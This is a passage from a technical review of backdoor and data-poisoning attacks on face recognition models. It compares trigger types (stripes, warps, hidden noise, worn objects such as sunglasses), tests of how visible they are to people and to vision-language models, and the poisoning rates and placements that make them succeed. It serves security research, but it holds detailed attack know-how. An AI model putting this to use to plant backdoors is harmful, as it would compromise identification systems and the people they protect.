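| Reduced colours (BPP) | 86.2% | 29.0% | 21.4% |
| Hidden code, different in each image (ISSBA) | 66.3% | 34.8% | 34.3% |
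| Slight warping (WaNet) | 57.7% | 28.5% | 35.4% |
| Inserted dog harness (VSSC) | 41.5% | 44.0% | 51.3% |

Participants recognised the blended cartoon almost every time, although its blend ratio was only 0.1. They did no better than chance with the inserted harness, and flagged genuine photographs slightly more often than poisoned ones.

The last row is not comparable with the others. For the other five attacks, participants had to separate altered photographs from ordinary ones. For VSSC, Wang and colleagues mixed the poisoned images with photographs of dogs that really wore a harness, so participants had to tell an artificial harness from a real one. If the comparison photographs had shown dogs without harnesses, anyone who knew the trigger could have picked out every poisoned image. The researchers say they chose this comparison because they were interested in whether the object fits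 the picture. That is reasonable, but the gap between 51.3% and 35.4% therefore doesn't show how much more natural a harness is than slight warping.

The VSSC result shows that the editing was realistic, but not whether the object itself attracts attention. If an attacker edited enormous purple sunglasses into portraits perfectly, participants comparing them with real portraits of people in such sunglasses could only guess, and the fooling rate would be 50%. A person checking passport photographs would still notice the sunglasses in the first altered portrait.

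The study also used pictures of dogs rather than faces. People notice small oddities more readily in a face, so a generator that inserts a convincing harness may not insert convincing glasses. Wang and colleagues did use VSSC to add green glasses and bandanas to faces, but their human study did not include those images. The 800 answers for each attack cover only ten poisoned pictures, so two or three unusually good or bad ones could noticeably change the result.

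Both kinds of error matter in practice. In a dataset of 10,000 photographs, 1% of them poisoned by warping, an inspector who performs like the participants would flag 58 of the 100 poisoned photographs but also about 2,820 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only one flagged photograph in 50 would be poisoned. With the blended cartoon, the inspector would flag 98 poisoned photographs and about 180 clean ones, so more than a third of the flagged photographs would be poisoned. Real inspectors would probably flag fewer images, both poisoned and clean, because the participants knew about the attacks and half of the images they saw were poisoned.

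### Human judgements of poisoned faces

*Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* reports the closest test on faces. It studies software that decides whether a picture of a face is real or computer-generated, not software that identifies people, but some of the triggers are the same. Twenty-two participants said which images they thought were poisoned.

Participants flagged the blended cartoon every time, ISSBA in 88.64% of cases, and a white square in the corner in 61.36%. They flagged the researchers' own triggers, which alter skin texture, smile or age, in 9.09% to 13.64% of cases. Warping had the lowest rate, at 6.82%, and participants flagged 2.27% of clean images.

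ISSBA hides its trigger in the picture and is usually considered invisible, yet participants flagged it more often than a plain white square. This supports the distinction that Wang and colleagues draw, since a small change from the original can still make a face look wrong. Oddly, participants missed the bright white square in almost two cases out of five. Some may have looked only at the face or not known what could count as poisoning.

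The warping attack used the same main settings in this study as in the study with dogs, but participants flagged only 7% of the warped images here, compared with 58% in the dog study. They also flagged only 2% of the clean images, compared with 29%, so they seem to have been more reluctant to call anything poisoned. The pictures and instructions differed too. Flagging rates therefore don't measure a fixed property of the trigger, and rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

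The sample is also small. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/44, which suggests that each participant saw two images per attack. Warping would then have been flagged in 3 of 44 answers and the smile trigger in 6. Even if all answers were independent, the plausible range would be about 2–18% for warping and 6–27% for the smile. The study can separate obvious triggers from subtle ones, but it can't rank the subtle ones. Researchers would need about 300 independent answers per trigger to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 7% and 14%.

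Two more recent experiments each cover part of the question. Fukiage's participants rated altered faces in 2026, but the alterations were not backdoor triggers. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) reports a study of poisoned text. Its 34 participants saw five samples at a time and chose the one that seemed least natural, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They picked out the sample with the trigger in 97.1% of cases for one trigger, but did worse than chance for two others, where the trigger was the topic of the text. Having everyone choose one of five avoids the problem that some people flag nearly everything and others almost nothing.

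*Sneaky Spikes* (2023) directly tested an image measure, SSIM, against human judgement. The researchers used SSIM to select triggers for recordings of hand gestures, made with a camera that registers only changes in brightness. They then asked 25 people to pick out the compromised images. How often people noticed a trigger depended on its position and colour. A trigger that varied from image to image was the hardest to see, and one participant (4%) found it.

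### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can answer questions about a picture, so it can assess an image without a clean copy to compare it with. Wang and colleagues use one as a filter. After the generator inserts an object, a model such as GPT-4 checks whether the object is present and whether it is compatible with the background. If either check fails, the generator tries again, up to three times. If the image still fails, the researchers discard the photograph.

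They also use the filter to choose the object. They use a language model to list objects that could plausibly appear in every kind of picture in the dataset, insert each object into a sample of images with the generator, and keep the objects that pass at least half of the time. For photographs of food, nuts passed in 86% of cases and strawberries in 68%, but ice cubes in only 5%. An object can fail because it looks out of place or because the generator did not draw it. The filter raised the attack success rate by up to ten percentage points, perhaps largely by discarding images in which the trigger was missing. This gain measures how useful the filter is to an attacker, not how well it agrees with human judges.

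*From Detection to Correction* uses five vision-language models from 2025 to find poisoned photographs. The prompt lists examples of suspicious features to look for, including stickers, unnatural lipstick or eyeshadow, hats or glasses that seem digitally inserted, and grainy textures. The researchers then read each model's answer and recorded it as "clean" or "poisoned". A photograph counts as poisoned if at least three models' answers were recorded as "poisoned".

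In a test with 90 clean and ten poisoned photographs of celebrities, the models' majority vote caught all ten poisoned photographs and wrongly flagged five clean ones. Individually, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 35 of the clean photographs and Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 43 and missed three poisoned ones. On small pictures of animals and vehicles, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged nothing, so how readily it flagged images depended on the kind of image. Newer models may well be more consistent, but a naturalness score from any model means little without that model's error rate on clean photographs of the same kind.

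A model's judgment of naturalness also depends on the prompt. Celebrities often wear real makeup, and a model told to search for unnatural cosmetics may flag it as suspicious. Like a person, the model might judge the same image differently if asked whether it looks like an ordinary photograph. Using a model as the judge can also be circular. If an attacker keeps only the images that one vision-language model rates as plausible, approval from a similar model adds almost no evidence that people would agree.

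### What a sound test would need

In Fukiage's experiment, participants saw one face at a time and rated its naturalness from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (natural). Each participant rated the original and the altered version in separate trials, in random order, and the difference between the average ratings measured how much the alteration had harmed naturalness. After Fukiage removed inconsistent participants, 143 people remained, with about 36 ratings for each image. The original served as a baseline, but participants could not compare the two pictures side by side.

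A test of backdoor triggers would need further comparison images. For glasses, participants should see the person without glasses, the same person with digitally inserted glasses, and other people photographed in real glasses of ordinary and unusual designs. Comparing inserted and real glasses of the same design would show whether the editing is convincing, which is the only question the VSSC study addressed. Comparing ordinary and unusual real glasses would show whether the design itself draws attention.

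Participants should rate the images before anyone mentions attacks, because a warning changes what people look for. A second group could receive a full explanation and search for poisoned images, as a trained inspector would. Both groups need some obvious cases, such as a bright patch on the cheek, to confirm that participants are paying attention. The analysis must account for chance differences between pictures as well as between people, which Fukiage did by repeatedly resampling both.

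The images that people rate must also have the same trigger strength as the images used to measure the reported attack success rate. Otherwise, participants could rate a faint trigger while the model is tested with a strong one. An attack that uses faint glasses in training and full-strength ones in the test, like that of Chen and colleagues, needs separate judgements of the training images and of the person at the camera.

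Still images are enough to judge whether a trigger looks natural in the training data, preferably shown many at a time with names attached, as an inspector would see them. Judging whether it looks natural at the camera calls for video or live volunteers, because a guard sees a moving person for a few seconds, from several angles, and may find heavy makeup or a fixed smile stranger in person than in a cropped photograph.

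## Why do barely visible triggers often fail on faces?

Sun and colleagues compared six older triggers on face recognition models. On the smaller of their two datasets, a white patch and a blended noise pattern succeeded on every test image, while four triggers designed to be less conspicuous had average success rates between 11% and 58%. Invisibility seems to conflict directly with effectiveness here, which Sun and colleagues attribute largely to the variety among photographs of one person, since a model can miss a small change amid that variety. On the larger dataset, however, two of the four less conspicuous triggers succeeded on practically every image.

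### How the four triggers alter an image

The first trigger, SIG (for "signal"), covers the picture with faint stripes. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, add a wave to the brightness of each pixel column j in a picture with m columns:

$$v(j) = \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi f j}{m}\right)$$

Here Δ is the height of the wave in brightness steps (out of 255), and f is the number of waves across the picture. On traffic signs they used Δ = 20 and f = 6 and considered the stripes almost invisible. Such a sine wave has a mean squared error of Δ²/2 = 200, which gives a PSNR of about 25 dB on any picture. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) reports nearly the same PSNR in four tests.

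Refool (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020, *Reflection Backdoor*) imitates a photograph taken through glass by adding a dim copy of a second photograph to the first. The copy may be sharp, blurred as if out of focus, or doubled, as happens in a thick pane. The second photograph comes from a pool of 200 ordinary ones, so the poisoned images all contain reflections but share no single pattern. Reflections change the picture even more than the stripes do, with a PSNR of 18 to 24 dB in the same four tests.

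*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the picture slightly instead of adding anything to it. It lays a coarse grid of points over the image, shifts each point a little in a random direction, and smoothly stretches the picture to match. Every image gets the same shifts, but which pixels change depends on what the picture shows. Nguyen and Tran argue that people easily spot foreign content but are bad at noticing small changes of shape.

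ISSBA hides a short text, such as the target's name, in the image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) trains one network to write the text into an image as faint noise and a second to read it back. The noise differs from image to image, which makes the trigger sample-specific. Its PSNR on faces was 28.7 dB.

Only some of these triggers are barely visible. Nguyen and Tran explained the attacks to 40 people and asked them to sort 25 altered and 25 original traffic signs for each trigger. The participants missed 38.6% of the warped signs, but only 2.7% of those with stripes and 2.3% of those with reflections. In the face forgery study described earlier, participants flagged ISSBA in almost nine cases out of ten. The warp is the only one of the four that people have repeatedly found hard to see, so its results are the best evidence on whether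 invisibility makes a trigger less effective.

### A small change among varied photographs

A toy model shows how the variety among photographs of one person could hide a trigger. Suppose that the model reduces each photograph to a single score for the presence of the trigger. Clean photographs score 0 on average, with a standard deviation (spread) of s. The trigger adds a shift d to the score, and both groups follow a normal distribution. If the model reports the target whenever the score exceeds the midpoint d/2, then

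$$\text{caught} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2s}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{misfires} = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. "Caught" is the share of images with the trigger that set off the backdoor, and "misfires" is the share of clean images that do so.

| d/s | Caught (midpoint) | Misfires (midpoint) | Caught (fewest errors) | Misfires (fewest errors) |
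|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 4% | 0.35% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 93% | 0.5% |

The last two columns use the threshold that makes the fewest errors when 10% of the images are poisoned. Clean images are then nine times as common as poisoned ones, so the best threshold is higher. A trigger with d/s = 1 now works on only 4% of images, because the model makes fewer errors by ignoring it and treating the poisoned images as photographs with wrong names. When Nguyen and Tran made their warp very weak, the success rate fell while accuracy on clean images hardly changed, and they suggest the same explanation.

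In the toy model, a larger training set does not help the attacker, because a trigger with d/s = 1 is as hard to separate from ordinary variety among a million photographs as among a thousand. If variety alone makes invisible triggers fail, they should also fail on large datasets.

### The comparison on two face datasets

Sun and colleagues used 72 photographs of each of 62 people from PubFig, a collection of pictures of public figures, and 500 photographs of each of 270 people from the larger VGGFace2. They trained three kinds of network (Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16) at a stated poisoning rate of 10%. The patch was the small white square described earlier, and the blend was random noise at 20% opacity. The table below gives attack success rates on PubFig, with average benign accuracy in the last column.

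| Trigger (PubFig) | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Average | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | – | – | – | 89.0% |
| Patch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Blended noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| SIG | 3.2% | 13.6% | 16.4% | 11.1% | 85.8% |
| Refool | 17.3% | 25.9% | 31.8% | 25.0% | 85.4% |
| WaNet | 19.6% | 24.0% | 27.2% | 23.6% | 80.7% |
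| ISSBA | 63.8% | 99.3% | 11.1% | 58.1% | 69.2% |

On VGGFace2, most of the failures disappeared.

| Trigger (VGGFace2) | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Average | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | – | – | – | 98.7% |
| Patch | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Blended noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| SIG | 15.6% | 31.5% | 100% | 49.0% | 98.3% |
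| Refool | 46.1% | 58.8% | 99.4% | 68.1% | 98.3% |
| WaNet | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| ISSBA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.9% |

The makeup trigger that Sun and colleagues propose averaged 96.0% and 99.8%.

Visibility only partly explains which triggers in the tables work. Sun and colleagues call the blended noise conspicuous, but Chen and colleagues found random noise hard to notice at the same blend ratio. The overall size of the change does not predict success either. By the estimate given earlier, a white square of this size has a PSNR of about 33 dB, so averaged over the whole picture it is a much smaller change than the stripes at 25 dB. Yet the square worked every time on PubFig, and the stripes hardly ever did. The square has the advantage of being concentrated in one place and identical in every image.

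### What the larger dataset changes

WaNet's attack success rate rose from 23.6% on PubFig to 99.9% on the larger dataset. Under the toy model, this could not happen if the warp and the variety of the photographs stayed the same. Nothing suggests that the larger dataset was more uniform, since its creators describe it as a collection for recognising faces "across pose and age". The PubFig models probably failed to learn a learnable trigger. Sun and colleagues partly accept this, attributing the failures of WaNet and ISSBA to too few samples. Their explanation differs from the one based on variety and is less general, since it implies that invisible triggers fail only when data are scarce.

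The comparison cannot show which aspect of dataset size mattered. A poisoning rate of 10% means at most 446 poisoned images in PubFig and 13,500 in VGGFace2, about 30 times as many. All the models went through their training images 300 times, so the VGGFace2 models also had about 30 times as many opportunities to adjust to the trigger. In VGGFace2, poisoned images also made up a larger share of the photographs labeled with the target's name. Keeping the 62 people and raising only the number of photographs would have been more informative.

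A test by Nguyen and Tran also counts against variety as the main cause. They sorted about 200,000 celebrity photographs into eight classes by whether the person wore heavy makeup, had an open mouth and was smiling, and their warp succeeded on 99.3% of test images. Each class contained photographs of many people, which must vary more than photographs of one person. But the task differed from face recognition, because the model had to tell apart only eight classes and had an average of about 25,000 pictures of each.

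### Correct labels are a handicap of their own

SIG and Refool are clean-label attacks, which are harder to carry out whatever the trigger looks like, so their low scores may have little to do with visibility. Barni and colleagues tested SIG on handwritten digits and traffic signs, but not on faces. On digits, success dropped quickly when they poisoned less than 20% of the target class, and they estimated that SIG needs roughly ten times as many poisoned images as an attack with false labels. Poisoning too much of the class makes the model rely on the stripes, so it no longer recognises the target without them. On traffic signs, they often needed much stronger stripes at test time than in training, and their success rates are averages over the seven kinds of sign that were easiest to attack.

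A clean-label attacker can poison only the target's photographs, so a rate of 10% is impossible in the comparison by Sun and colleagues. Those photographs make up only 1.6% of the PubFig images and 0.4% of the VGGFace2 images. Sun and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this, and the meaning of SIG's 11% depends on it. If they poisoned 10% of the target's photographs, SIG had about seven poisoned images on PubFig. If they poisoned all of them, the training data had no photographs of the target without stripes. If they put the stripes on other people's photographs and changed the names, they did not test a clean-label attack.

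Variety among the photographs also does not easily explain the results for VGG-16. All the networks learned from the same people in VGGFace2, with the same variety among the photographs, but SIG succeeded on all images with VGG-16 and on only 15.6% with Inception-v3. Refool succeeded on 99.4% with VGG-16 and 46.1% with Inception-v3.

*Narcissus* (2022) best isolates the effect of the labels. It poisoned 25 of 50,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles, once with false labels and once with correct ones. Correct labels cut the success rate of a patch from 88.1% to 2.6%, and that of a blended pattern from 78.0% to 1.4%. Both are visible triggers that did very well in the tables above. On PubFig, with only three poisoned images, the blended pattern's success rate fell from 30.2% to 1.6%, while the patch failed with either kind of label.

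Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking on faces. They used 60 people from PubFig and 5,181 training photographs, about as many as Sun and colleagues, and poisoned 20% of the target's images. Refool's reflections succeeded on 81.3% of test images and SIG's stripes on 69.0%, but the patch succeeded on only 42.9%. They do not say clearly whether the patch images kept their correct labels. If the images did, the patch lacked its usual advantage of false labels. Either way, reflections and stripes can work on a small face dataset.

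The choice of images may explain some of the differences. According to *Wicked Oddities*, early clean-label attacks needed high poisoning rates or failed because they picked the images to poison at random, even though some images contribute far more to an attack than others.

### Did WaNet and ISSBA get a fair test?

Nguyen and Tran designed WaNet for an attacker who controls the whole training process and hands over a finished model. They warp 10% of the images and label them as the target. In what they call the noise mode, another 20% get a slightly different warp and keep their correct labels, which teaches the model to respond only to one exact warp.

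Sun and colleagues excluded attacks that require control of training, for fairness, but kept WaNet. They say they used its original settings but don't mention whether these included the noise mode. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* treats WaNet the same way, so this seems to be a habit in the field.

Leaving out the noise mode probably did not cause the failure. When Nguyen and Tran left it out on small images of objects, the attack succeeded about as often, although detection software then found the backdoor. On PubFig, keeping the noise mode might have hurt the attack more than leaving it out, because the model would have had to distinguish two very similar warps with only a few hundred examples of each.

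The strength of the warp is a more likely problem. Nguyen and Tran move the grid points by half a pixel on average in each direction, in pictures 28 to 64 pixels wide. Half a pixel is 1.6% of the width of a 32-pixel picture, but only 0.2% of the width of the 224-pixel pictures that Sun and colleagues used. If they kept the same setting, their warp was seven times weaker relative to the face. The models trained on VGGFace2 still learned it, which again suggests that a faint trigger needs more training, not that faces conceal it.

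ISSBA does not require control of training, but papers report conflicting results. Li and colleagues tested it on 100 people with 380 photographs each, also at a poisoning rate of 10%. The attack succeeded on every test image, and benign accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.5%, or from 96.9% to 96.3% with VGG-16. Sun and colleagues also used VGG-16, on a dataset several times larger, but their benign accuracy fell from 99.2% to 76.6%. Neither a shortage of data nor the variety of faces can explain this difference, so the two groups probably implemented the attack differently. Sun and colleagues do not report whether the misidentified people were mistaken for the target, which would suggest that the backdoor was misfiring.

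Li and colleagues also added the noise made for one picture to a different picture. On photographs of objects, the success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3%, but on faces it stayed at 98.1%. They suspect that faces are alike enough for a trigger made for one to work on another. If so, that similarity helps this attack, whereas in the explanation from variety, faces hinder it.

### Faint triggers that work with few photographs

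*Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021) is the clearest counterexample. Its trigger, FTrojan, adds a fine, regular grain to every block of 32 by 32 pixels, usually in the colour information rather than the brightness. The experiment used 5,274 training photographs of 60 people from PubFig and a ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 89.5%, almost the same as the 89.2% Sun and colleagues got with this type of network. At a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 264 images, four of the five versions of the trigger had a PSNR between 38 and 41 dB and succeeded on 97.9% to 99.9% of test images. Benign accuracy fell by at most slightly more than one percentage point. WaNet had a success rate of 24.0% on a similar dataset and network at twice the poisoning rate.

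The squared error of these four versions is at least 18 times smaller than that of the SIG stripes. The toy model is consistent with this if the spread s depends on what the model measures. Light and pose change the broad areas of brightness in a face from one photograph to the next, and SIG's six waves, each about 37 pixels wide in these pictures, are on the same scale. Fine grain varies much less, so even a small shift stands out. Tests of FTrojan on traffic signs and small pictures of objects fit this explanation. With coarse patterns the success rate ranged from 14% to 84%, but with medium and fine patterns of the same strength it was always above 90%. However, smoothing the image can remove fine patterns.

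*Narcissus* contradicts Sun and colleagues about faces. It describes face datasets as less diverse than collections of objects, and gives this as one reason its attack worked so well on them. The trigger is a noise pattern computed to increase a model's confidence in the target. With three correctly labelled poisoned images among 12,454 photographs of 83 people, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of test images. The noise changed each pixel by at most 16 brightness steps in training but by up to 48 in the test, so the result shows that a faint trigger can plant the backdoor, but not whether one that faint can also activate it.

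The two claims about diversity conflict less than they seem to. Photographs of one person vary, but cropped and aligned faces are much more alike than pictures of birds or frogs taken from all angles. Variety within a class can't be a special obstacle on faces if object datasets, where most of these triggers first worked, have more of it.

### How much of the conflict is real?

Making a given type of trigger fainter reduces its effectiveness. Nguyen and Tran found this with weaker warps, Barni and colleagues with weaker stripes, and Chen and colleagues with lower blend ratios. The amount of training data affects how faint a trigger can be before it fails. WaNet on PubFig is the best evidence that faintness matters for faces, since the trigger really is hard to see and all three networks learned it poorly. It also lowered benign accuracy by eight points, as one would expect if the poisoned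 images acted like labelling errors during training.

Comparisons between different types of trigger do not support a general rule that fainter triggers work less well on faces. FTrojan is much fainter than SIG but far more effective on a face dataset of about the same size, and the low scores of SIG and Refool may be due more to their labels than to their appearance. The tables by Sun and colleagues therefore show that particular triggers, at particular settings, fail on about 4,500 photographs, but not that faces in general resist invisible triggers.

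The PubFig results would matter to an attacker who targets a company with 60 employees and a few thousand photographs. Against a model trained on hundreds of thousands of photographs, an attacker loses almost no effectiveness by using the warp, at least while they can edit the image file that reaches the model. Wang and colleagues tested the same kind of invisible trigger under harder conditions, in face verification and on printed photographs.

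## Do everyday objects make natural and effective triggers?

Everyday objects worn in front of the camera, such as sunglasses, seem to avoid the conflict between visibility and effectiveness. Wenger and colleagues tested this idea most fully, by photographing volunteers with seven objects and using each as a trigger.

### Seven objects on ten volunteers

The seven objects were coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos (an outline and a filled-in design), white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Six women and four men posed with each object for a phone camera, indoors and outdoors. Of the 3,205 photographs, 535 show the volunteers without any object, and the other 2,670 average about 380 per object.

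The researchers took three networks already trained for face recognition on large public datasets and retrained the final layers of each to recognise the ten volunteers. At a poisoning rate of 25%, the training set contained about 140 photographs of volunteers with the object, all labelled as the target. They tested the attack on about 240 other photographs with the object. The table gives the average attack success rate over the ten possible targets, with benign accuracy in brackets.

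| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – (100%) | – (100%) | – (99%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Coloured dots | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
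| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

Wenger and colleagues conclude that every object except the earrings succeeds more than 90% of the time, but white tape succeeds only 81% of the time on DenseNet. The dots and tattoos lower the benign accuracy of DenseNet and ResNet50 by seven to ten points, which a developer might well notice. Only the sunglasses combine a high success rate with a loss of at most one point on all three networks, while the bandana does so on two.

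The best triggers in this experiment, the sunglasses and the bandana, were among the more ordinary objects. They were also the largest of the seven, so the results don't show that looking ordinary helps. But both objects are examples of a large trigger that is inconspicuous, whereas a large white square or cartoon stands out.

On VGG16, the success rate of the six effective objects rose quickly with the poisoning rate and levelled off at 98% or more. The researchers put the necessary poisoning rate at 15–25%. Even 15% means about 75 poisoned photographs under the name of a person who has about 43 genuine ones. The earrings reached only 80% success at a poisoning rate of 40%, and benign accuracy had fallen to 75% by then.

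All of these poisoned photographs are labeled with a false name, which someone inspecting the data may notice. The object's ordinary look therefore protects the attacker mainly when they are in front of the camera.

### Why the earrings failed

The earrings are about as large as the tattoos, which worked well, so size does not explain why the earrings failed. Wenger and colleagues suspected that the earrings failed because of their position, and used class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a model's answer. In a model poisoned with earrings, the highlighted parts were on the face, whether or not the person wore the earrings.

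The researchers then used editing software to move the earrings in the photographs and trained new models for each position. Attack success fell as the earrings moved away from the centre of the face. In another test, they put the earrings in the middle of the face and moved the sunglasses and bandana to the neck. Benign accuracy is again in brackets.

| Object | Network | On the face | Off the face |
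|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | VGG16 | 99% (100%) | 69% (91%) |
| Earrings | ResNet50 | 98% (85%) | 58% (88%) |
| Earrings | DenseNet | 100% (93%) | 86% (63%) |
| Bandana | VGG16 | 98% (100%) | 72% (93%) |
| Bandana | ResNet50 | 99% (100%) | 88% (66%) |
| Bandana | DenseNet | 98% (94%) | 95% (64%) |
| Sunglasses | VGG16 | 99% (100%) | 81% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | ResNet50 | 100% (100%) | 73% (78%) |
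| Sunglasses | DenseNet | 95% (98%) | 100% (82%) |

On VGG16 and ResNet50, every object triggers the backdoor less often when it is off the face. The pattern is weaker on DenseNet, where the bandana's success rate drops by only three points and sunglasses succeed more often at the neck than on the eyes. Position still affects DenseNet's benign accuracy, which falls by 30 points for the bandana and 16 for the sunglasses when they are moved off the face.

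Wenger and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the trigger's failure. Training pushes the model to label the poisoned photographs as the target. If the model makes little use of an object at the edge of the picture, it links that label to features of the faces instead, and then mistakes clean photographs with those features for the target. The researchers found that when the model misidentified a clean photograph, it tended to label it as the target.

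This side effect also inflates the success rate. When the trigger is earrings worn on the ears, DenseNet gets 37% of ordinary photographs wrong. If it labels nearly all of these as the target, and the target's own photographs make up another 10% of the test, then it labels almost half of all photographs without earrings as the target. Much of the 85% success rate would then not be due to the trigger.

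Earrings are perhaps the least remarkable of the seven objects, but they work reliably as triggers only in the middle of the face, where people do not wear them. Wenger and colleagues argue that attackers still have plenty of objects to choose from, which is true if stickers and tape count. If the object also has to look normal where it is placed, attackers are mostly limited to glasses, masks, facial hair and makeup.

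### Attackers with less control

The main experiment assumes an attacker who can poison photographs of everyone in the dataset. Wenger and colleagues also used a larger dataset with 65 public figures, in which they poisoned only the volunteers' photographs. There, the bandana and both tattoos remained almost as effective as the sunglasses, with success rates of 97–99%. The dots and white tape, which would look strangest on a face, lost the most effectiveness. The success rate fell to 85% for the dots, with a standard deviation of 12 points between targets, and to 68% for white tape.

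An attacker may also be unable to photograph anyone wearing the object, so the researchers pasted pictures of the sunglasses and the bandana onto clean photographs, trained models on them at poisoning rates of up to 40%, and tested the models on people wearing the real objects. The real objects worked about as well as the pasted ones. This agrees with the camera test by Chen and colleagues, although in both studies people wore the same object that appeared in the pasted pictures.

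### How ordinary are the objects?

Wenger and colleagues chose objects that are common and easy to buy, but did not ask anyone whether they look natural on a face. Being easy to buy is weak evidence of that, and calling all seven "everyday objects" hides differences in how natural they look. A strip of white tape or a group of coloured dots on someone's face would draw attention in almost any setting. Facial tattoos are rare in most places, and a bandana may be normal at a festival but not in a bank.

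In the later paper *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) photographed ten other volunteers with seven objects and judged for themselves whether each object looks natural on a face. They rated sunglasses and face masks unnatural and a fake beard natural. Neither group consulted outside observers, so the literature contains two opposite judgements of sunglasses and no measurement of how natural they look.

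Their attack also differs in its training photographs, which keep their correct labels and do not show the object. Some of the target's photographs contain faint noise, computed so that the model processes them much like photographs of one particular accomplice wearing the object. Only this accomplice is supposed to be able to use the trigger. The object therefore has to look natural only when the accomplice wears it in front of the camera. Someone checking the training data would have to notice the noise.

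The table shows the success rates for two accomplice-target pairs. The noise altered 10% of the target's photographs, changing each pixel in them by at most eight of 255 brightness steps.

| Object | Natural, according to the researchers | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake beard | Yes | 71.1% | 97.8% |
| Hat | Yes | 62.8% | 19.7% |
| Earrings | Yes | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Headband | Yes | 8.3% | 0.0% |
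| Face mask | No | 93.7% | 58.5% |
| Sunglasses | No | 46.6% | 25.3% |
| Sticker | No | 0.0% | 65.1% |

The naturalness ratings do not predict success. The fake beard and the headband are both rated natural, but the beard did very well and the headband hardly worked. The earrings failed again, in a different attack and on different people, which supports the explanation based on their position. Some of the other differences may be due to chance. For the second pair, Dao and colleagues report a 51.4% success rate with sunglasses in another test, twice the figure in the table, although the settings appear to be the same.

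They suggest that the same object works for one pair of accomplice and target but not another because it helps more if it hides the features the model uses to recognise the accomplice, and if the target's photographs already contain something similar. For example, a clean model relied on the area around the eyes to recognise one volunteer but on the right cheek to recognise another, so sunglasses disrupted recognition of the first much more.

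Stronger noise made the attack more effective but also more visible. With a limit of 16 brightness steps, sunglasses succeeded on 97.8–100% of images for all five pairs in the main test, compared with 0–98% with a limit of eight. Dao and colleagues then changed how they computed the noise, to make it smoother and fit it to the content of the picture. For one pair, this made the attack more effective and the training images less conspicuous, raising the success rate from 51.9% to 97.8% and the PSNR from 29.8 to 36.9 dB.

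### When the trigger is out of place or partly covered

Glasses can slip and hair can fall over a bandana, so a trigger may not look the same in use as it did in training. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) measured how much a trigger can differ from its training form before it stops working. Their trigger was a semi-transparent square that other researchers had computed to suit a particular model. It doesn't look like an everyday object, but its simple shape made it easy to move and distort in a controlled way.

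The model distinguished 2,622 people and recognised about 75% of them in clean photographs, three percentage points fewer than the original model without a backdoor. With the trigger in its usual place, 89% of their photographs set off the backdoor. The rate was close to 100% for 1,000 photographs of people outside this group, perhaps because the model had no correct name to choose instead of the target's.

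Most changes lowered the success rate steadily as they became stronger. Shrinking the square lowered it much more than enlarging it did. Covering the square's inner or upper-left part mattered more than covering an equal area at the outer edge or lower right. Changes in sharpness made almost no difference. The success rate stayed at 50% or higher for all changes too slight for a person to see. Misplacement and partial covering were among the most serious problems for the attacker.

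Moving the square towards the centre of the picture made the attack more successful, in line with the results for earrings. But the backdoor also worked better in photographs where the square did not touch the face, which seems to contradict those results.

Those photographs tend to show small faces, which even the model without a backdoor had trouble recognising. When Pasquini and Böhme removed the square, the difference between these photographs and the others grew. The backdoored model was therefore classifying many poorly recognised faces as the target even without the trigger, much as DenseNet did in the earrings experiment. This makes the finding weak evidence that a trigger works better beside the face than on it.

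Pasquini and Böhme also printed the square and asked eight volunteers to hold it next to their faces in front of a webcam. The printed square succeeded about as often as the digital one in the same position, though the model was usually less confident. The test favored the attacker because a red frame on the screen showed each person exactly where to hold the print.

Changes in position should cause less trouble for worn objects than for a card held in the hand. Glasses rest on the nose and ears, so they stay in nearly the same place relative to the eyes. They also scale with the face as the person moves, and software that crops and aligns faces largely removes such differences. Partial covering is still a problem for any object that hair or a hand can hide.

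### Objects drawn by an image generator

Pasting the same cut-out of a pair of glasses onto thousands of faces gives the training images little variety and often looks artificial. Wang and colleagues instead used an image generator to draw the object. For faces, they used Stable Diffusion with two additions that let a reference picture and the structure of the original photograph guide the result. The generator fits the glasses or bandana to each face, so the object's shape, angle and lighting vary.

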